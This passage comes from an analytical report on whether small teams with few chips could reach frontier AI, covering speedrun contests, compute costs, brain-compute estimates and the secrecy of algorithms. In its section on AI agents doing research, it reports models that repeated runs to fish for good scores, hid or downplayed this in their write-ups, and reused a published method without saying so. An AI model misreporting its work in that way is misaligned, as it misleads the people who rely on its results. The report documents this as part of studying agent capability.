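Speed-ups multiply, so these three figures account for the whole 31-fold gain, apart from rounding. The second classification sorts the ideas by how hard they were to think of. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, which leaves a speed-up of only about 1.5 times for the deep ones. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released library. At first the contestants mostly caught up with published research, and they invented more later. Only one of the first 20 records contained an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

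The one early invention was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights, which cut the training time by about a fifth. It also worked on far larger models. In 2025 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot made two adjustments to Muon for larger models and found that training with it then took only about half as much compute as with AdamW. After adding another fix to stop some of the numbers inside the network from growing too large, Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and took about a million times more compute than a speedrun model. Jordan had published Muon in a blog post, and soon joined OpenAI.

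Muon is good evidence that somebody with eight chips can find a method that frontier developers have missed. But its inventor did not get a lead from it, because anyone could read the code, and the companies with the most chips had the most to gain from halving their compute. Most of the other records may never matter outside the contest. Some rely on details of the H100, and others suit only a very small model that stops training at a loss of exactly 3.28. Prime Intellect, an AI company that uses the speedrun to test AI agents, is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest will scale.

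The contest also helps to explain Barnett's rising costs. Two of the most successful contestants said they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and that people often worked on a single H100 until the final test. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Interviews and an AI model's reading of the code suggest that all the work up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, less than one person's working year. In the later part of the contest, each 1% improvement took around 16 hours, with no clear sign that improvements were getting harder to find. These rough estimates leave out the research behind the borrowed ideas, but they suggest that researchers used more compute partly because they had it, and not only because they had run out of ideas that needed little compute.

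The contest has not produced a jump. From early 2025 to April 2026, contestants cut the training time by another 57%, but no single record contributed more than 8%. Hanson expected this pattern. However, the contestants were refining a transformer, not looking for a different kind of learning algorithm.

### Two very small models

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a small laboratory in Singapore, announced a result that looked more like a jump. Their model had 27 million weights and a design loosely modelled on the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. They trained it on about a thousand puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test that involves working out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. It solved 41% of the public test puzzles, more than some language models thousands of times its size. *Hierarchical Reasoning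 Model* (2025) describes it as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation". Posts about it on X drew more than four million views.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, checked the model on private puzzles. It solved 32% of them for $148.50, which the organisation called impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved 2%.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the staff then tested which parts of the system made it work. They replaced the brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, kept everything else, and came within about five percentage points of the original score without tuning anything. The model also feeds its answer back into itself and revises it several times. This mattered much more, though it got little attention in the HRM paper. A single revision raised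 the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it.

The model also learned much less about puzzles in general than you would think from its headline score. Its training data included the worked examples, though not the answers, from the puzzles it was later tested on. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The model learns to associate each puzzle's identification number with a rule, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it did not see in training.

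A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published a simpler version on her own. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces the separate modules for planning and detail with one small network of 7 million weights that revises its answer repeatedly. She reported that it solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after a few days of training on four H100s. Her paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers in ARC Prize's 2025 contest.

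Her model shares the main limitation of Sapient's. Researchers who tested the published weights found that the model solved nothing when they replaced a puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one. They also found that nearly 11 points of its score on ARC-AGI-1 came from generating a thousand answers to altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. The model had reached most of its remaining accuracy after the first round of revision.

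Large language models soon moved well ahead on the harder test. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2.20 each. The start-up Poetiq, also a small team, got the best result, 54% at $30 a puzzle, with a system that repeatedly refined the answers of an existing frontier model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

These two models support part of the case for small teams. One person with four chips beat much larger systems on a well-known test of reasoning, using a short, readable program. But the success was on one kind of puzzle and did not show that the method could learn languages or run a company. The first model shows a second way a small test can mislead. A team may find a real improvement but credit the wrong part of its program, then scale up a part that hardly mattered, which in this case was the brain-inspired design.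 Outsiders found the mistake within about two months because Sapient had published its code, whereas a secretive team would have had to find it alone.

### Can AI agents do the research?

If small teams lack ideas and skilled work, AI agents might supply them. By early 2026, AI agents had helped set four of the 77 speedrun records. All four were modest changes based on existing techniques, although one agent noticed that one of the program's settings had not taken effect for months. Each record also credits a person, so nobody outside those teams knows how much the agents did alone.

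In July 2026 researchers published a more controlled test. They gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 H100s to try to improve a speedrun record from March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Two older models reported progress that disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. At the estimated human rate of $2,500 per 1%, the same budget would have paid for an improvement of about 4%. The contest's maintainer said the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he would have accepted most of their ideas.

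Others who have run research agents describe similar behaviour. Prime Intellect found its agents very good at tuning and at combining known methods, but the agents needed new human records to keep improving. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy's view that his agents' improvements were real but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

A small team would most need the ability to invent new training methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether a model could invent one as good as a method that people had recently published and the model had never seen. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization, lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, which thirty chips provide in about four days.

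Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also slowed training. At equal training time the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A small team that relied on such agents would need people able to check everything the agents reported, and would have few to spare.

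Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match it. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method from memory without disclosing this. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the full text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that AI agents still have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Their test covers only one human invention, and they stress that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

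Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in July 2026 with questions that had no single score to improve. They gave agents two questions from research that was not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, whereas in research it often isn't. Success would be even harder to verify in a search for a new kind of learning algorithm, because early on nobody would know which score should improve.

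These tests measure what agents can do alone. Agents seem to be much more useful when they work with skilled people. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

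The estimate is based mainly on an internal index of test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

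Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers speed up. If so, a small team would have to rediscover some of what Anthropic already knows about doing research with AI.

The assessment and the Epoch AI test are compatible, because agents can save Anthropic's people time without inventing anything like the transformer. Anthropic has people to choose the problems and judge the results, unreleased models to help them, and a great deal of compute for experiments. A small team with a good idea of its own could get the same kind of help from public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those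 models' abilities in AI research as rising fast. As of late 2026, a team without an idea probably could not count on an agent to find one.

### Who gains most from cheaper research?

Research takes labour and experiments, and agents make only the labour cheaper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to estimate how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods. If each had contributed half of earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. A simple formula that gives them equal weight is

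rate of discovery = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

A company would need nine times as much labour to triple the rate without more compute. Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times as much, since the size of the speed-up is uncertain. She raises it to perhaps ten times today because researchers find the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

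By the same formula, a large company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips would make discoveries about 400 times as fast as a small team with 20 researchers and 30 chips, because it has 50 times the labour and about 3,300 times the compute. If agents made every researcher ten times as productive, both would speed up about 3.2-fold, so the ratio between them would not change.

If agents did all the research, labour would also depend on chips, and each group would divide its chips between running agents and running experiments. The company has 3,300 times as many chips as the team, so it would make discoveries about 3,300 times as fast. This is true whatever the relative weight of labour and experiments, provided that doubling both doubles the rate of discovery. Human talent, the one resource in which the team was only 50-fold behind, would no longer affect the rate of discovery.

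The formula leaves out some advantages of being small. A company with 1,000 researchers may duplicate work or lose time to coordination, and Yudkowsky doubted that core research gains much from more than about fifty people. Agents that only write and debug code may also help a small team more than the company, which already had engineers for that. If ideas are the bottleneck, as the speedrun contestant said, extra chips for experiments help less than the square root implies.

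Experiments already account for most of the cost of automated research. In the speedrun test with 32 H100s, they made up about 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs, although the researchers thought their setup was wasteful. Bigger models make experiments much more expensive. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests for research agents out of real model development, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, or almost four weeks on 30 H100s.

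In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) sees the same trend in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers make a model more useful. He says that complete frontier-level work is becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining had become by early 2023. He also thinks the published research has large gaps around ideas that will matter in five years or more, which gives smaller groups something to work on.

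Large companies can also use more of the agents' labour. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Peter Wildeford guessed that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

Cheap labour from agents could also take away the small team's best protection, which is that nobody else is pursuing the same ideas. A company with expensive researchers has good reason to keep them on language models. If agents became able to pursue unfamiliar ideas, the company could give 1% of its 100,000 chips to learning algorithms that its own staff considered a waste of time, and still use more than thirty times the team's hardware. In tests so far, agents have mostly returned to already published ideas, so a small team with an original idea still has some time to pursue it alone.

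## What does frontier capability need besides the code?

A team that has written the right program still has to train it, which takes chips and data, and then run enough copies to make a difference. The team may also need practical skills that nobody has written down. Outsiders can roughly estimate most of these needs for language models. A different kind of learning algorithm might need much less, and estimates of how much computing a brain does suggest how much less.

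### The final training run

The best-known frontier model with a modest training cost is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares its final training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

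Most of the saving came from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. The companies trained on similar amounts of text, 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek and 15.6 trillion for Meta. At six operations per active weight per token, DeepSeek's run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Meta's about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

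DeepSeek was very efficient, but it was far larger than a garage project. Its training run took about two months on 2,048 H800s. Thirty H800s would need more than ten years to repeat it. DeepSeek valued the run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, so Keen could have paid for it out of its first $20 million. But that figure leaves out all the earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek's technical report lists about 200 contributors, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought around 10,000 A100s (the chip before the H100) several years earlier.

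### Experiments and everyday use

In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares to the public. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. At $3 an hour each, that would rent about 850,000 H100s for three months, or 28,000 times as many chips as a team with thirty. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and pays various prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier.

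Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's first-half compute bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. So Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in six months. Final training runs are probably a small part of this spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. A rival that copies DeepSeek's savings on the final run therefore avoids only a fraction of what the frontier companies spend.

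The speedrun contestants found several useful methods with very little compute, so some of this spending may be wasteful. Josephson argues that it still gives leading laboratories an advantage. They consider an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s small, but it is large enough to reveal methods whose value depends on scale. One such method is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its developers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and Josephson accepts this as a fair point.

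Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training it. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 fills 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine 80-gigabyte H100s, and thirty could hold three copies. A small team could therefore run a model of that size for its own use, but it could not serve millions of customers. That limits its growth, because frontier companies use revenue from customers to pay for more chips. In one quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. A team that keeps its method secret and sells nothing has no such income.

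Frontier companies are also ordering far more hardware than they have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the contracts last up to twenty years, so the total is a poor measure of present capacity. Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion.

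Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus campus in Memphis has about 670,000 AI chips, draws 1.29 gigawatts and represents some $48.7 billion of capital, as reported in *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). That is about $73,000 a chip, so a small team's thirty chips would cost around $2.2 million at that rate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's July count of more than 60 giant data centres, in operation or under construction. Together they have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The world total would then be about 44 million H100s, and thirty chips are less than a millionth of that.

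Some very large companies are also far behind in computing capacity. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

### How much of a model's score comes from compute?

Companies could be spending so much by mistake. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the answer in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its weights, its training tokens and six. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. Then they fitted this equation:

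ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side, called the log-odds, lets the equation work for scores near 0% or 100%. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term covers improvements that spread through the whole field. The developer term is a company's lasting advantage over small developers at equal compute, the "secret sauce" in the title. The remainder is specific to one model.

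Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. The last period's term was 0.69, so shared progress since the first period reduced the compute needed by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The largest developer term was Nvidia's, at 1.41, which corresponds to a factor of about 61.

At the frontier, the corrected score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. That is an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds.

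| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute (about 5,000-fold) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, apart from rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have improved performance by more than the total gain, but part of that was offset because GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively than OpenAI's other models did. By a related calculation, compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues summarise compute's share of frontier performance as 80 to 90%.

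That summary is based on two models, and the training compute for one of them, GPT-4.5, is a third party's estimate because OpenAI has never published the figure. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the rise. The coefficient of 0.79 is also uncertain at the frontier. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers fitted only the 61 larger models from major developers. At that rate, 5,000 times more compute would add about 1.7, or two-thirds of the rise. Compute remained the largest source of progress when the researchers repeated the main analysis without the models whose compute a third party had estimated. So compute was probably the main cause, but "80 to 90%" is more precise than the evidence justifies.

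The results for smaller models look better for a small team. A 61-fold advantage would let 30 chips do the work of about 1,800, nearly as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The smallest model from a major developer to pass a 15% score took 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the beginning. The reduction was close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

But part of this saving is an artifact of how the researchers counted compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, which set the later record, by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training what was left on another 94 billion tokens. The compute figure for it, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, matches that last step alone. Training the larger model had taken roughly 300 times as much. Microsoft, whose advantage was almost as large as Nvidia's, trained many of its small models on text that bigger models had written. Both companies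 needed bigger models to train small ones with so little compute.

The frontier companies' advantages are harder to measure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer terms are both positive, but so imprecise that the true values could be zero. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers is estimated at only 2.3-fold, and it could also have no advantage.

Models from the same company varied in compute efficiency almost as much as companies did. After adjusting for compute and release date, the researchers found that a company's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. On a second test, which covered competition mathematics, the difference was 186-fold. Some of this reflects specialisation, since a company may train one model for mathematics and another for conversation. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and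 nearly half was not explained by compute, release date or developer.

The data stop in March 2025, leave out reasoning models and depend mainly on one exam. They also cover only language models, so they may not apply to the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects.

### Data and training environments

Raw text is the easiest data for a small team to obtain. FineWeb, a free collection of filtered web pages, has about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta and DeepSeek used. Frontier companies also pay for data that isn't available for free. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers. They buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop, where a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments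 over the following year.

Collecting data can also lead to legal costs later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Whether a new kind of AI would avoid these costs depends on where it gets its experience. AlphaZero needed no human games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly from a page of rules. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a company or a laboratory. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that once his small experiments pointed in the right direction, he would "push an entire lifetime of information and experience" through the system. He would first have to collect that material. Video and books could provide much of it cheaply, but their content doesn't change in response to what the learner does.

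### Know-how that nobody writes down

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing or code. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design also depends on it. They had interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers used computer programs to predict how a bomb would explode, but the programs simplified the physics, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. Newcomers acquired that judgement over years of working with experienced designers and comparing predictions with actual tests.

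MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If governments stopped designing and testing bombs for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire and die, and the documents they left would not be enough to replace it. Later generations would have to reinvent part of the technology.

The history of the atomic bomb offers some support. Robert Oppenheimer planned Los Alamos expecting to need about a hundred scientists and technicians, but the staff grew into the thousands. Britain had sent scientists to work there, yet it still took more than five years to go from its January 1947 decision to build its own bomb to its first test. Britain spent much of that time producing plutonium, so the delay reflects more than the time needed to acquire know-how.

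An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The laboratory asked three young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a bomb from public information. For most of the project no more than two of them worked on it at a time, and in under three years they produced a design that experts judged workable. But they only had to design the bomb, and when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing and experienced staff worked out the result for them.

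AI researchers rely less on judgement of this kind because they can test their ideas easily. A weapons designer might wait a year for one test, while a programmer with thirty chips can run several experiments a day. Software can also be copied exactly. Making a metal part from a blueprint still takes a skilled machinist, but a training program runs the same way for anyone with the right hardware and data.

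Much of the unwritten skill in frontier AI is in running large computers. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Its engineers had to find failing chips quickly and restart without losing much work. At the same rate per chip, a group of thirty would be interrupted about once every ten weeks. A small team could work without most of this expertise until it tried to scale up.

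Some skills matter at every size, such as choosing which experiment to run next or noticing that a good score comes from a mistake. Companies seem to value these skills, as Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth over $100 million in 2025. The wide spread in efficiency between models from the same company suggests that even experienced staff can't reliably produce an efficient model, although differences in purpose explain some of it.

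If a small team invented a new learning algorithm, it would at first have an advantage in tacit knowledge. Only the team would know how the new system tends to fail, because everyone else's habits would come from training transformers. That could protect its lead for a while, even if a rival read the code.

### What companies founded on an idea have raised

Several companies were founded on the belief that current methods lack something important. Carmack's company, Keen, is the cheapest of them. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that he was spending little of its $20 million and wanted to find his half-dozen missing insights "before I go waste $100 million of someone's money". He was reading work from the 1970s to the 1990s because he suspected that some ideas had failed only for lack of computing power. He also said he might find two clever things and then join forces with somebody else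 or sell the company. Even he planned to follow a cheap search for ideas with an expensive run.

Other founders raised the money for the expensive stage at the start. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised $3 billion with a staff of about twenty. In 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, which aims to build AI that learns how the physical world works. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, raised about $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build AI that learns by trial and error instead of from human text. For comparison, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

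| Company | Money raised | H100s it could rent for a year with all of it, at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | $20 million | 760 |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 38,000 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | about $1.1 billion | 42,000 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion | 114,000 |
| Anthropic | $141 billion | 5.4 million |

Of these companies, only Anthropic has published what it spends on compute, so the last column gives only an upper limit. Safe Superintelligence has the headcount of a small team but could afford thousands of times as much hardware as such a team.

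In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sutskever said the gap in research compute between his company, Safe Superintelligence, and larger companies was smaller than it looked, because the larger ones use so much of their compute to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts count against this claim, since they show that Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months than Safe Superintelligence had raised by then. Sutskever also said that nobody needs the largest computer to show that an idea works, which fits the history of the transformer.

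These companies have produced few results so far, apart from Keen's Atari robot. By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had released neither a model nor a description of its method, and Ndea had not released a model. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, founded Ndea in January 2025 with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to combine deep learning with an automated search for short programs. Most of these companies are too young for their lack of results to be strong evidence. Their funding shows that a famous researcher can raise a billion dollars on an idea alone, so compute is less of a barrier for a famous researcher than for an unknown team with the same idea.

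### How much would a brain-like method need?

Nearly all of these costs are for language models, and Byrnes replies that a better algorithm would not incur them. One way to check this is to estimate how much computing it would take to match a human brain, as Joe Carlsmith did in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take a computer 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high figures gives 10¹⁷.

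Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so on the middle figure, the computing in a lifetime of learning comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A thousand H100s, each running at its peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would finish in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

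| Brain's computing (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 30 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 3 hours | 4 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 days | 13 months |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 years | 106 years |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 32,000 years | 1 million years |

Real training programs run chips at perhaps 40% of their peak speed, so thirty chips would need more than two and a half years to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that the middle estimate implies. Still, that is less than a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Byrnes believes one gaming card would be enough, which implies a figure of about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If the true figure is near the top of that range, a small team could not train the system on its own chips.

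The calculation assumes an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, and Greenblatt expects early versions to be a thousand times less efficient. It also covers only one successful run. A team that needed a hundred full-length attempts would use 10²⁶ FLOP, though it could abandon most failures early. Babies are also born with drives, instincts and a brain layout supplied by evolution. The genome's small size limits how much information that can be, but someone would have to write it into the program or find a substitute.

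Memory is a separate problem. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections would take 100,000 gigabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Thirty H100s hold 2,400 gigabytes. Carmack thinks an AI would need far fewer numbers than the brain has connections, because brains are "really sloppy" and do many things that hardly matter. If he is wrong, the team would have to keep most of the system on slower storage, and training would take much longer than the table indicates.

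To fit 32 years of experience into 12 days, the learner would also have to take it in almost a thousand times faster than a person does. That is possible with text and recorded video, but a real robot arm can't move that much faster, and customers don't answer emails that much sooner. Many copies could gather experience at the same time, as long as the algorithm could combine what they learned.

Even if training took little compute, the number of chips would still limit how many copies the team could run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, thirty chips could run at most thirty human-level AIs at human speed, while the Colossus campus could run hundreds of thousands. Thirty tireless researchers would greatly help a small company, but a frontier laboratory already employs many more people. To pull suddenly ahead of everyone else on its own hardware, the team would need each copy to be far more capable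 than a person.

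## Would stolen or published code be enough to catch up?

A small team that trains a powerful system on thirty chips has to keep its method secret from organisations that own a hundred thousand. Those organisations could catch up by obtaining the idea behind the method, the codebase or the trained weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that an important idea may take only a 30-minute call to explain. At ordinary speaking speed, that is about 4,500 words, or 25 kilobytes of text. A codebase of 30,000 lines, in the range Carmack expects, takes up about 1.2 megabytes. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than half a million times as much as the codebase, and the weights of larger models take up terabytes.

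| What someone obtains | Typical size | What they can do at once | What they still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Kilobytes | Choose better experiments | Code, chips, data, skilled people |
| Codebase | About a megabyte | Start training | Chips, data, some unwritten know-how |
| Weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Run the model | Chips to run it on, and a method for building the next one |

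Early work on AI security focused on model weights. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND warned that stealing them would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels", because the weights are the product of everything the developer invested in data, algorithms and computing. The thief could run the model immediately without doing any research.

An algorithmic secret is useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught language models to follow instructions. A company that stole it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have used the method to improve every model it trained afterwards.

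### Why a short secret is harder to guard

A company can keep weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers. Copying DeepSeek-V3's weights over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 15 hours, while copying the 30,000-line codebase would take a tenth of a second. Researchers also have to read and change code every day, so many machines hold copies of it. They discuss the ideas in meetings and remember them when they change jobs.

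Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between a secret's value and its complexity, so the most valuable secrets may not be protected by their size. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The researchers treat a training system of tens of thousands of lines as large and comparatively hard to steal. Carmack's program would be about that size, which is long compared with the idea behind it.

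The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the secret they need. This suits a large training system, where one group can handle data and another can coordinate the chips. It would do less for a simple core of intelligence, since a method that fits on a page has few parts to divide. The strictest protection in the report, meant to resist the most capable states, includes isolated buildings, travel limits and on-site living quarters. The 20 experts mostly agreed that such measures would be very costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Most of them worked in security and only one in AI research, so the group knew more about how secrets leak than about how much a rival could do with them.

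A small team's secret is easier to keep because few people know it. But the team could not afford the strictest protection, and if it rents chips, it has to run its code on somebody else's machines.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness that the leading American laboratories' algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. He predicted that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period ended in mid-2026. No such leak has been publicly confirmed, but a successful theft might never become public, so it is hard to tell whether he was right.

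Aschenbrenner did think companies could protect short secrets. He pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage even though their employees could give all of it away in an hour's conversation. He estimated that only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. The comparison with trading firms only partly supports him. A trading method usually stops working once many firms use it, so anyone who buys the secret has a reason not to spread it further. A learning algorithm would work equally well however many people had it, so its buyers would not have that reason to keep it secret.

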